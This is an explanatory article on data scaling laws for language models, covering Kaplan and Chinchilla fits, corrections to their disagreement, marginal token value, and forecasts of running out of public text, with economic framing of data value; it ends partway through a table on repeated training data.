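# Data scaling laws for language models and their use in modelling the value of data

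## Loss, training text and the meaning of data value

A data scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a language model's prediction error to the amount of text in its training. As the amount of text grows, the error falls along a smooth curve over a wide range, so researchers can fit the curve to small training runs and use it to predict the results of larger ones. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted some of the best-known curves at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University. Economists have since become interested in these laws because a formula that predicts the improvement from another billion words might also help estimate what those words are worth to the firm that holds them or to an economy that uses them. Whether it does depends on what the error measures, how far the curve holds beyond the original experiments, and how a lower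 error relates to money.

### From a predicted word to a loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used a dataset of 16.2 billion words, scraped from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their tokenizer had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and split the dataset into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

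Training begins with pretraining, in which the model works through a very large body of text and predicts the next token at every position. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label anything, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing*, because the text itself supplies the right answers. This process can teach a model both skills and facts. A model that puts a high probability on "2" after "The square root of 4 is" has learned a little arithmetic, and a model that can name the writer of "A Room of One's Own" has learned a fact about Virginia Woolf.

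The loss measures how well the model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate prediction with a toy model that has only four candidates after the words "So long and thanks for", which are "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The real next word is "all", so the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the next word had been "that", the loss would have been 2.53. After "all", the model gives the next word, "the", a probability of 0.77, so the loss is 0.26. The average loss over the two words is 0.54.

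Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Here it is e^0.54, or about 1.7, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.7 equally likely words. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats loss and perplexity as interchangeable because each determines the other. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also describes training as building a compressor. The link between prediction and compression is a standard result of information theory. An ideal code uses one bit for a token with probability one half and two bits for a token with probability one quarter, so better prediction produces shorter files.

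Losses can be compared only when the text, the tokenizer and the test are the same. A model can memorise its training text, so researchers measure the loss on text kept out of training; Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens. The tokenizer also affects the loss, since longer tokens are harder to predict and a text contains fewer of them. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have distorted OpenAI's published record. A loss of 2.1 on one company's code therefore can't be ranked against a loss of 2.4 on another's news articles.

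### Parameters, compute and the power law

The loss depends on the amount of training text, the number of parameters and the amount of training compute. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets. The models in the 2020 experiments had between 768 and 1.5 billion of them, excluding the tables that translate tokens into numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, which Kaplan and colleagues estimate as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six operations per parameter per token are a multiplication and an addition to make the prediction, and roughly four more to calculate the adjustment to the parameters. One pass of their largest model over 22 billion tokens would take about 2 × 10^20 operations, or a little over two days on a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second. Text that is free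 to obtain still costs money to train on, since at a fixed model size twice the text requires twice the compute.

With a large enough model, the relation between loss and data is close to a power law. A common form is

L(D) = E + B / D^β

where L is the loss after training on D tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the floor that no amount of data removes according to the fitted curve. Some such floor is to be expected, because several continuations of "thanks for" are perfectly good English and no reader could be sure which one a stranger had chosen. The rest, B / D^β, is the reducible loss. B sets its size, and the data exponent β sets how quickly it shrinks. Subtract E from both sides and take logarithms:

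log(L − E) = log B − β log D

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −β. The reducible loss is therefore a straight line on a chart where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by ten, and researchers can read the exponent from its slope. The total loss curves on the same chart, flattening as it nears E. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without the floor E, though they expected their curves to level off before the loss reached zero.

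In a hypothetical example of the formula, the loss floor is 2.0, the loss at one billion tokens is 3.0, and β is 0.32, so each doubling of data removes about a fifth of the reducible loss.

| Training tokens (billions) | Loss | Reducible loss | Gain from the last doubling | Gain per added billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 1.000 | – | – |
| 2 | 2.800 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 2.640 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
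| 8 | 2.512 | 0.512 | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| 16 | 2.410 | 0.410 | 0.102 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 2.328 | 0.328 | 0.082 | 0.005 |

Each doubling removes a fifth of the remaining reducible loss, so the reductions get smaller from row to row. Each doubling also takes twice as much new text as the one before, so the gain per added token falls much faster than the gain per doubling. Economists call this diminishing returns, and its severity depends on β. On the invented curve, halving the reducible loss takes about 8.6 times the data. With an exponent of 0.1, close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for data, it would take about a thousand times.

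Returns to data also diminish, independently of the exponent, when the text grows but the model stays the same size. The model's size then limits performance, and further text reduces the loss by less than the power law for data alone would predict. The marginal token is therefore worth more to a developer who can also afford a larger model.

Lu (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that the laws are useful precisely because they let developers forecast progress despite diminishing returns, and adds that this progress has remained economically meaningful. But Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarise experimental results without giving a complete causal mechanism. Without an agreed mechanism, developers have little warning of where the fitted trend will stop holding.

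### Four meanings of "value"

The value of data can mean how much it lowers a model's loss, how much it improves performance on tasks, how much it raises revenue or output, or the price someone will pay for it. These are measured in different units, and a scaling law gives only the reduction in loss.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that loss measures next-token prediction and not success at solving tasks, but finds it striking how well the two still go together. However, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and the training program rewards good results. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and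 is now Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss as a forecast of a model's strength after pretraining, but notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

The relationship between loss and performance also changes over time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same base-model loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose by about 6.9 points a year. That is roughly half (range 35 to 75 per cent) the pace at which the best open models improved overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to leading companies' closed models. If a similar estimate does, a conversion from loss to performance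 fitted in 2025 was already out of date in 2026, because the same text and the same loss supported a more capable product.

Estimating revenue or output from loss requires a further link. Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, a talk on research with the economist Charles Jones, describes data as a factor of production, an input like labour or machinery, which improves a product or lowers its cost, and gives voice recognition and self-driving cars as examples. How much a given improvement earns depends on customers, so revenue can follow a different pattern from the gains in loss. Suppose, on the invented curve, that every 0.1 reduction in loss brings in 50 million dollars a year. The doubling from 8 to 16 billion tokens is then worth about 51 million and the next one about 41 million, so revenue diminishes along with the gains in loss. Now suppose instead, with the same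 scaling law, that nobody buys the product until its loss drops below 2.35, and that it then earns 100 million. Every doubling up to 16 billion tokens is worth nothing, and the doubling to 32 billion is worth the full 100 million.

The calculation has a simple form. If T is task performance and R is revenue, the revenue from one more token is the product of three slopes:

dR/dD = (dR/dT) × (dT/dL) × (dL/dD)

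Scaling experiments measure the last slope. A data-value model, an economic model that turns an amount of data into output, profit or a price, also needs the other two, which must be measured or assumed. Some economic models leave them out and put a scaling law directly into the equation for output.

The market price of data also depends on bargaining and law. A buyer will not knowingly pay more than the data would add to profit, and an owner will not accept less than the sale would cost them. The price falls between these limits, which can be far apart. If a developer can collect similar text from the open web, an archive may sell cheaply even if training on it would lower the loss considerably. A fee may also buy protection from a lawsuit over text the developer already has, which makes it a poor measure of the effect of additional tokens.

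### Marginal value, stocks and shared use

The marginal value of data is the gain from adding one more unit to a given stock, whichever of the four meanings applies. Total value is the gain from having the whole stock instead of none, or instead of some smaller starting amount. The two differ greatly when the curve is steep at first and then flattens. On the invented curve, going from 1 to 32 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.67, an average of about 0.022 per billion, but at 32 billion, one more billion lowers it by only about 0.003. Someone who priced the whole collection at the marginal rate would credit it with only about 0.10 of the 0.67 reduction, while someone who priced the next purchase at the average rate would overpay more than sixfold.

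So the same text is worth different amounts to different holders. A firm's stock of data is what it has accumulated, and its flow is what it receives in each period. Suppose two firms on the invented curve each receive a flow of 2 billion new tokens a year. The first year's flow lowers the loss by 0.30 for a newcomer with a stock of 1 billion tokens, but by only 0.006, nearly fifty times less, for an incumbent with 32 billion. To remove a fixed share of its reducible loss each year, the incumbent would need to increase its stock by a fixed percentage, which requires an ever larger flow. This analysis assumes that old text is as useful as new text. If text becomes less relevant with age, part of the flow only offsets that decline, and the incumbent's lead is smaller than its stock suggests.

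Data differs from oil in a basic way because it is nonrival, meaning that many firms can use it at once without using it up. Only one refinery can use a given barrel of oil, and a machine can be in only one factory at a time. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020), the paper behind Tonetti's talk, derives increasing returns from this property. A firm that builds a second plant, with the same staff and machines as the first, can double its output while both plants use the same data. If it doubles the data as well, output more than doubles. This is compatible with the diminishing returns in the table, which describe one model using more and more text, because the increasing returns arise when more producers use the same text.

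Because data is nonrival, its value to its owner can also differ from its value to everyone. If ten developers could each gain from an archive, its total value is the sum of their gains, minus whatever they lose by competing with one another. The owner may still refuse to share it. Jones and Tonetti argue that firms may hoard data for fear that a rival will use it to displace them, and that broad use can bring social gains even after allowing for privacy. Their leading examples are location histories, medical records and driving data. Much web text is already open to anyone with a scraper, but the argument fits private archives well. A firm that buys exclusive rights to an archive pays partly for better predictions and partly to keep the text from its competitors, and this exclusivity can raise the price without lowering any model's loss.

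## Training experiments: how loss falls as text is added

The best-known experiments behind data scaling laws, published in 2017, 2020 and 2022, reported data exponents for language ranging from 0.066 to 0.28. Much of that spread comes from differences in formulas and training set-ups, so an exponent from one study can't simply be used in another study's equation.

### Learning curves across several tasks

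In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu tested whether error falls predictably with data in machine learning generally. They shuffled a large training set and cut it into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, with the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. For each subset they searched for the model size that performed best, because a model of fixed size would eventually have run out of capacity and flattened the curve. They scored every model on the same held-out data. The experiments took roughly 50 years of processor time.

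In every domain, error plotted against the amount of data on logarithmic axes fell along a straight line, but the slopes were very different. The last column below, calculated from the exponent, gives the increase in data that would halve the error if the line continued that far.

| Task | Error measured | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 9 times |
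| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| German–English translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Text, character by character | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Text, word by word | Loss | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

The error measures differ, so the rows are only loosely comparable, but error clearly fell most slowly for language as data was added. Statistical theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain the much smaller values they found.

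Changing the architecture moved the curve up or down but barely changed its slope. Three different word-prediction networks all gave an exponent of 0.0656, to within one per cent. A better design of this kind lowers the loss at every data size, but each doubling of the text still reduces it by the same percentage.

The power law covered only the middle of the learning curve. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the image models did no better than guessing. With enough data, loss should level off at a floor, although the team saw this only on toy problems. The exponent depends heavily on whether the formula includes a constant for that floor. In the translation experiments, two models of fixed size followed a power law plus a constant, with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. A curve without a constant, fitted to the best model at each data size, gave the 0.128 in the table.

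### Kaplan: a small exponent and a preference for large models

Kaplan and colleagues turned to transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. To isolate the effect of text, they trained one 36-layer model on subsets of their web dataset and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text stopped falling. The results fitted

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095, with D_c = 5.4 × 10^13

Here D is the number of tokens in the subset, and D_c is the number of tokens (54 trillion) at which the formula gives a loss of 1. The value of D_c depends on the tokenizer and has no fundamental meaning. Each doubling of the text reduces the loss by about 6.4 per cent, because 2^−0.095 is about 0.936. The fit covered a little over two orders of magnitude in D.

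A second formula combined text with model size:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

N_c plays the same role for the number of parameters, N, as D_c does for tokens. The exponents α_N and α_D determine how fast the loss falls with model size and with data, and the team fitted them at 0.076 and 0.103. The formula worked well except on the smallest subset, about 20 million tokens, which the model saw in full in 40 updates and soon began to memorise. The team calculated from this fit that a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much text to avoid a penalty from overfitting.

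Their advice on spending a compute budget favoured large models even more strongly. They estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, where C is training compute. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on the same amount.

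### Chinchilla: three estimates and a test

Two years later, a DeepMind team reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate how best to split compute between model size and amount of training text.

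The first approach used complete training curves. The team trained each model size with four different training lengths, then found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. A power law fitted to these lowest-loss runs gave a best model size proportional to C^0.50, where C is compute.

In the second method, the team fixed nine compute budgets, between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations, and varied the model size within each. At a fixed budget, a smaller model trains on more text and a larger one on less, and the loss is lowest at an intermediate size. The team fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and took the model size at its minimum. This optimal size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.49.

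The third method fitted a single equation to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

This is the earlier data formula, with its floor E and data penalty B / D^β, plus a penalty for having only N parameters. A sets the size of the new penalty, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The equation implies that the best model size is proportional to C^0.46.

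All three exponents are close to one half, so model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. But the amount of text that very large models need is still quite uncertain. For a model with a trillion parameters, the first method recommends 21 trillion tokens, the second 26.5 trillion and the third 94 trillion.

The team then tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as Gopher, which was four times larger but was trained on less than a quarter of the text. Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 per cent. In the fitted equation, the benefit of the extra text, which lowers the data penalty from 0.251 to 0.163, outweighs the effect of shrinking the model, which raises the size penalty from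 0.052 to 0.083. The test was convincing, but it compared only two large runs, and the team had no runs at intermediate scales.

### Why the advice differed

The disagreement affects estimates of the demand for text. If compute grows a thousandfold, the text needed grows by a factor of about 6.5 under Kaplan's exponent and 32 under an exponent of one half.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of training (warmup) and then lower it (decay). Kaplan's team had used the same long decay schedule for every run. A model measured partway through such a schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so short runs looked worse than they should have.

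Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's set-up on two web datasets, then corrected one feature after another. The baseline for comparison is 0.88, the exponent Kaplan's team found before adjusting for batch size, the amount of text processed between updates. The adjustment lowered it to 0.73.

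| Cumulative change to the set-up | Model-size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Model-size exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimizer settings, drop the decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10 per cent in the larger models and about 90 per cent in the smallest, which changes the slope of the whole curve. Warmup had a similar effect for small models. It lasted 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size, so small models needed extra text to complete it. Learning-rate decay, the cause first suspected, made little difference, and the final set-up reached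 Chinchilla's result without it.

Pearce and Song (2024) offered a second explanation at almost the same time. Their paper, *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, calculates what Kaplan's team would have measured if the Chinchilla equation were true. Kaplan's team had excluded the embedding parameters, which translate tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model's parameters. With that exclusion, and over Kaplan's range of model sizes, the Chinchilla equation gives an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. As a check, Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

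Both papers therefore explain the difference mainly by how Kaplan's team counted parameters and compute in small models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the older kind of explanation, that Kaplan used early, unconverged training, in contrast to runs trained to convergence. That is hard to reconcile with the corrected experiments, and the Chinchilla runs did not reach convergence either.

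The data exponents, Kaplan's 0.095 and Chinchilla's 0.28, also conflict less than they appear to, because Kaplan's describes the whole loss and Chinchilla's describes only the part that more text can remove. Without the penalty for limited model size, the Chinchilla equation implies that one per cent more text lowers the total loss by about 0.12 per cent at 1 billion tokens and 0.08 per cent at 10 billion. Kaplan's 0.095 lies between the two. The match is rough, since the teams used different text and tokenizers and defined D differently. In Kaplan's data experiment, D was the size of a dataset that the model could read repeatedly, whereas the Chinchilla runs used less than one full pass over theirs. Pearce and Song found a similar explanation for the compute exponents. Using a formula without a floor lowered Chinchilla's exponent from between 0.155 and 0.178 to between 0.066 and 0.069, near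 Kaplan's 0.057.

The Chinchilla form is the better starting point for valuing data. It includes a floor on the loss, so its exponent doesn't drift merely because the floor makes up a growing share of the loss.

### The marginal value of a token

In the Chinchilla equation, only the third term depends on the amount of text. Writing it as B × D^(−β) and differentiating gives

∂L/∂D = −βB / D^(β+1)

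The marginal value of a token, measured as the reduction in loss, is βB / D^(β+1). Because of the extra 1 in the exponent, returns per token shrink much faster than returns per doubling. With β = 0.28, ten times the text divides the data penalty by 10^0.28, or 1.9, and the marginal value by 10^1.28, or 19.

The table applies the published constants. The last column repeats the calculation with the less rounded exponent of 0.2849, which Pearce and Song give.

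| Training tokens | Data penalty, B/D^β | Gain from doubling the text | Gain per added billion tokens | Same, with β = 0.2849 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.179 | 0.032 | 0.0000502 | 0.0000446 |
| 2 trillion | 0.148 | 0.026 | 0.0000207 | 0.0000183 |
| 10 trillion | 0.094 | 0.017 | 0.0000026 | 0.0000023 |

Increasing the training text from 1 trillion to 2 trillion tokens cuts the value of the next billion tokens by nearly 60 per cent. Doubling the text at 10 trillion tokens brings about half the gain of doubling it at 1 trillion, but takes ten times as much new text. Rounding the exponent in its third decimal place changes the marginal values by more than a tenth, because D, the number of tokens, is so large.

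There is stronger evidence for how fast loss falls than for its level. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (*Skaling*, 2026) estimated the slope of the loss directly from an existing grid of 404 training runs, without first choosing a scaling formula. They found that the reduction in loss from each added token fell roughly as D^−1.3, where D is the number of training tokens. This is very close to the D^−1.28 of the published Chinchilla equation.

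The level depends on both B and β, and errors in the two tend to offset each other within the fitted range but not beyond it. All three rows of the table are above 500 billion tokens, where the original experiments stopped. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla equation describes its own runs well but predicts held-out runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found that the published constants fit a reconstruction of the original data poorly, and that the corrected β is about 0.37. The table's individual entries are therefore illustrative and should not be used in a price calculation as they stand.

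### Why text needs a larger model

The marginal formula doesn't include model size, N, so taken literally, another billion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount in a tiny model as in a huge one. Under the Chinchilla equation, text and model size are still complements in a budget, so a developer who buys more of one should also buy more of the other.

A model with 1 billion parameters has a size penalty of 0.354, so no amount of text can bring its loss below 1.69 + 0.354, or about 2.04. A model with 70 billion parameters reaches that loss after training on fewer than 250 billion tokens.

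The best split follows from the cost of training, C ≈ 6ND. At a fixed budget, a model that is one per cent larger leaves room for about one per cent less text. The larger model lowers the loss by one per cent of αA/N^α, and the missing text raises it by one per cent of βB/D^β. At the optimum the two changes cancel:

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

If the left side is larger, the developer should move compute from text to parameters. Substituting D = C/6N gives a best model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and a best amount of text that grows as C^(α/(α+β)). With the less rounded constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, these exponents are 0.46 and 0.54, so the best model size and the best amount of text both increase with the compute budget.

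Model size and text are complements in a more direct sense in Kaplan's joint formula, where the model's size affects how much each added token lowers the loss. Under that formula, doubling the text from 5 billion to 10 billion tokens lowers the loss of a 10-million-parameter model by 0.2 per cent and that of a billion-parameter model by 3 per cent. Under the Chinchilla equation, the doubling lowers both models' loss by the same absolute amount.

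Measured losses fall between the two. In the 404 runs, Videau and colleagues found that increasing model size and text together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects, which an additive equation rules out. The interaction is modest. Their estimates imply that a model ten times larger gains about 17 per cent more from each added token. They propose a formula that includes it:

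L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla equation. When k is below 1, the gain from a token rises with model size. A data-value model that multiplies the Chinchilla slope by a price therefore somewhat understates what text is worth to developers of the largest models, and overstates it for developers of small ones.

A model of fixed size can stop improving as data is added. In the speech experiments of Hestness and colleagues, a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, trained a language model with 2.4 million trainable parameters on nested subsets of a news archive. With about 30 per cent of the text, the model reached 90 per cent of the accuracy it had with all of it. This is consistent with diminishing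 returns, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text, because every run made 150 passes over its subset and so the models with less text also received fewer updates.

Developers often train models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists about 1.7 training tokens per parameter for GPT-3, 20 for Chinchilla and roughly 1,875 for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A ratio of 20 minimises loss for a given training budget, but that budget excludes the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so a company with many users may keep training one even when the last trillion tokens reduce loss only slightly. Part of the text's value to that company is the money it saves by not running a larger model, which loss doesn't measure.

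### Fits for current architectures

Researchers in recent work agree more on the general shape of the curve than on its constants. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the data exponent is always about one third because of how transformers turn scores into probabilities. In their account, the choice of text and architecture changes the coefficients, such as B, but not the exponents. They show that curves with an exponent of exactly one third fit both the Chinchilla runs and the newer 404-run grid.

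That evidence is suggestive at best. Liu and Gore fixed the exponent in advance and left out Chinchilla runs with too little training, so a good fit shows only that one third is compatible with the data, and other values may be too. Estimates from the Chinchilla experiments alone vary a good deal. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted 217 of the lower-compute runs and obtained a β of 0.44 or 0.46, depending on whether the fit used the logarithm of the loss or the loss itself.

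Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, so "model size" can mean either all the parameters or only the active ones. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) selects a formula in which β changes with the logarithm of the number of experts. Letting β also depend on how many languages the training text covers did not improve the predictions. This supports the part of Liu and Gore's claim about text but counts against the part about architecture, though the experiments covered only a limited number of expert counts.

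*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) keeps the usual b/D^β term and adds terms for sparsity, the degree to which experts go unused in a mixture-of-experts model. The equation fitted well for any single way of dividing up the experts, but its coefficients changed substantially when the division changed. A developer with such a model therefore can't use a curve fitted to conventional models to estimate the value of a token, and may need a new fit when the expert design changes.

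For conventional models, the interaction between model size and amount of text matters most when one is large relative to the other. On a new grid of 134 runs, Videau and colleagues withheld the three runs that were largest in both model size and amount of text. The Chinchilla equation's predictions of their losses were off by 5.2 per cent on average, and those of the version with k by 0.7 per cent. On the older grid, the same test gave errors of 2.5 and 2.3 per cent, a negligible improvement. The new term is well worth including for predictions at the edges of a grid, but one good result on three runs doesn't show how accurate it would be at the scale of a commercial model.

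### One source and one recipe

All these experiments vary the amount of text while keeping its source roughly constant. Hestness's team, for example, shuffled its data so that each subset would resemble the whole. A fitted curve therefore describes the effect of adding more text drawn at random from the same mixture.

The checks on other text do not compare the value of different kinds of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their second method on C4, a collection of web pages, and on computer code from GitHub, and found model-size exponents of 0.50 and 0.53. These exponents describe how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. They depend on the ratio of α to β but not on B, so a token of code could lower the loss many times more than a token of web text without changing the exponents. Kaplan and colleagues tested their web-trained models on books and Wikipedia,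 where the loss was higher by a nearly constant amount and improved in step with the loss on web text. This showed how useful web text is for predicting books, but they did not test the effect of adding books to the training data.

Using the same training settings at every scale can also distort the curve. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warmup and better optimizer settings lowered the loss considerably in small runs but only marginally in large ones. Poor settings therefore exaggerate the benefit of scale. Hestness's team had the opposite problem. On their largest subsets, the loss drifted above the power law until they retuned the batch size and learning rate. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling studies by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), attributes conflicting conclusions about the best token-to-parameter ratio to differences in equations, training set-ups and fitting methods.

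A company that already trains on 10 trillion tokens of web text can use such a curve to estimate the gain from adding more web text. Adding a hospital's records or a publisher's archive would change the mix of data as well as the amount, so the company can't estimate that gain from values of B and β fitted to web text.

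## Experiments with a limited supply of text

The Chinchilla runs used fresh text throughout, and developers who follow the resulting recommendations need more of it as their compute grows. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each year the amount of web text grows by about 3 per cent, while the compute developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. To make up for the shortfall, developers can train on the same text several times. How well that works affects both when text runs out and how much a buyer should pay for more.

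### When public text runs out

In the best-known forecast, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) at the research institute Epoch AI compared the stock of public human-written text with the size of the largest training sets. They revised their estimates in 2024. They start from Google's index, which they estimate at 250 billion pages. A page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token about 4, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. All three figures are uncertain, and a simulation over their ranges gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

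Much of this text is of little use. Based on filtering experiments, Epoch AI expected developers to keep between 10 and 40 per cent of it. Epoch AI then multiplied the remainder by three to five, because a model can learn more from a second or third pass over the same text. The two adjustments largely offset each other. Epoch AI estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

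The largest known training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years. The team combined this trend with a projection of how much compute developers will be able to afford, and estimated that training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

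Demand grows so fast in this model that even large errors in the estimated stock of text change the date of the shortage only a little. A stock ten times larger would last another 2.6 years. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of mostly private text, but using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate users' privacy. Paying people to write more would not solve the problem either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

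The date when the stock is fully used depends more on how developers train their models. Epoch AI projected 2027 if developers use five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter to save on running costs, and 2025 if they use a hundred times the optimal number.

The end of 2026 falls within the forecast window but before the median date. The 2.4-fold trend implies training sets of about 60 trillion tokens in 2026, a fifth of the central stock estimate. Fivefold overtraining would raise that by a factor of √5, to about 130 trillion, which is above the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Outsiders can't easily check these figures, because some leading companies don't publish the size of their training sets. Elon Musk has claimed that AI has already exhausted all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes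 this view, and by Epoch AI's estimates both claims were premature.

A 2022 forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024 proved wrong, and the revised forecast gave a later date after newer studies found that well-filtered web pages can match or beat curated sources. The shortage is more immediate for other languages. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content, and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. After filtering, one widely used web collection yields only around 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian.

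### How repeated text loses value

The multiplier of three to five in the forecast comes from experiments first released in 2023. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters on as many as 900 billion tokens, counting repeats. In the central comparison, they fixed the model and the total number of tokens and varied how many of those tokens were distinct. One 8.7-billion-parameter model was trained on 178 billion distinct tokens in a single pass, or epoch. Another was trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher, and its average score on 19 language tasks was no worse, at 26.8 against 26.2. The score fell to 22.4 with 14 epochs on 13 billion tokens, and to 18.3 with 44 epochs on 4 billion.

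To turn these results into a formula, the team assumed that each repeat of a text is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. The values of successive repeats then form a geometric series, and the sum is approximately

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. D′, the effective data, replaces D in the Chinchilla equation. It is the amount of fresh text that would improve the model as much in a single pass as the repeated data does. The constant R* sets how fast repeats lose value. Its fitted value is 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6 per cent less than the last.

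For a developer with 100 billion unique tokens, four epochs means three repeats:

D′ = 100 + 1,539 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) = 373 billion

With four epochs, the model processes 400 billion tokens and gets the benefit of 373 billion unique tokens. With 40 epochs, it processes 4 trillion and gets the benefit of only 1.52 trillion. The last column of the table uses the constants the team fitted for its web text, B = 1,488 and β = 0.353.

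| Epochs | Tokens processed (billions) | Effective data (billions) | Value of the last epoch (fresh text = 1) | Data penalty, B/D′^β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.195 |
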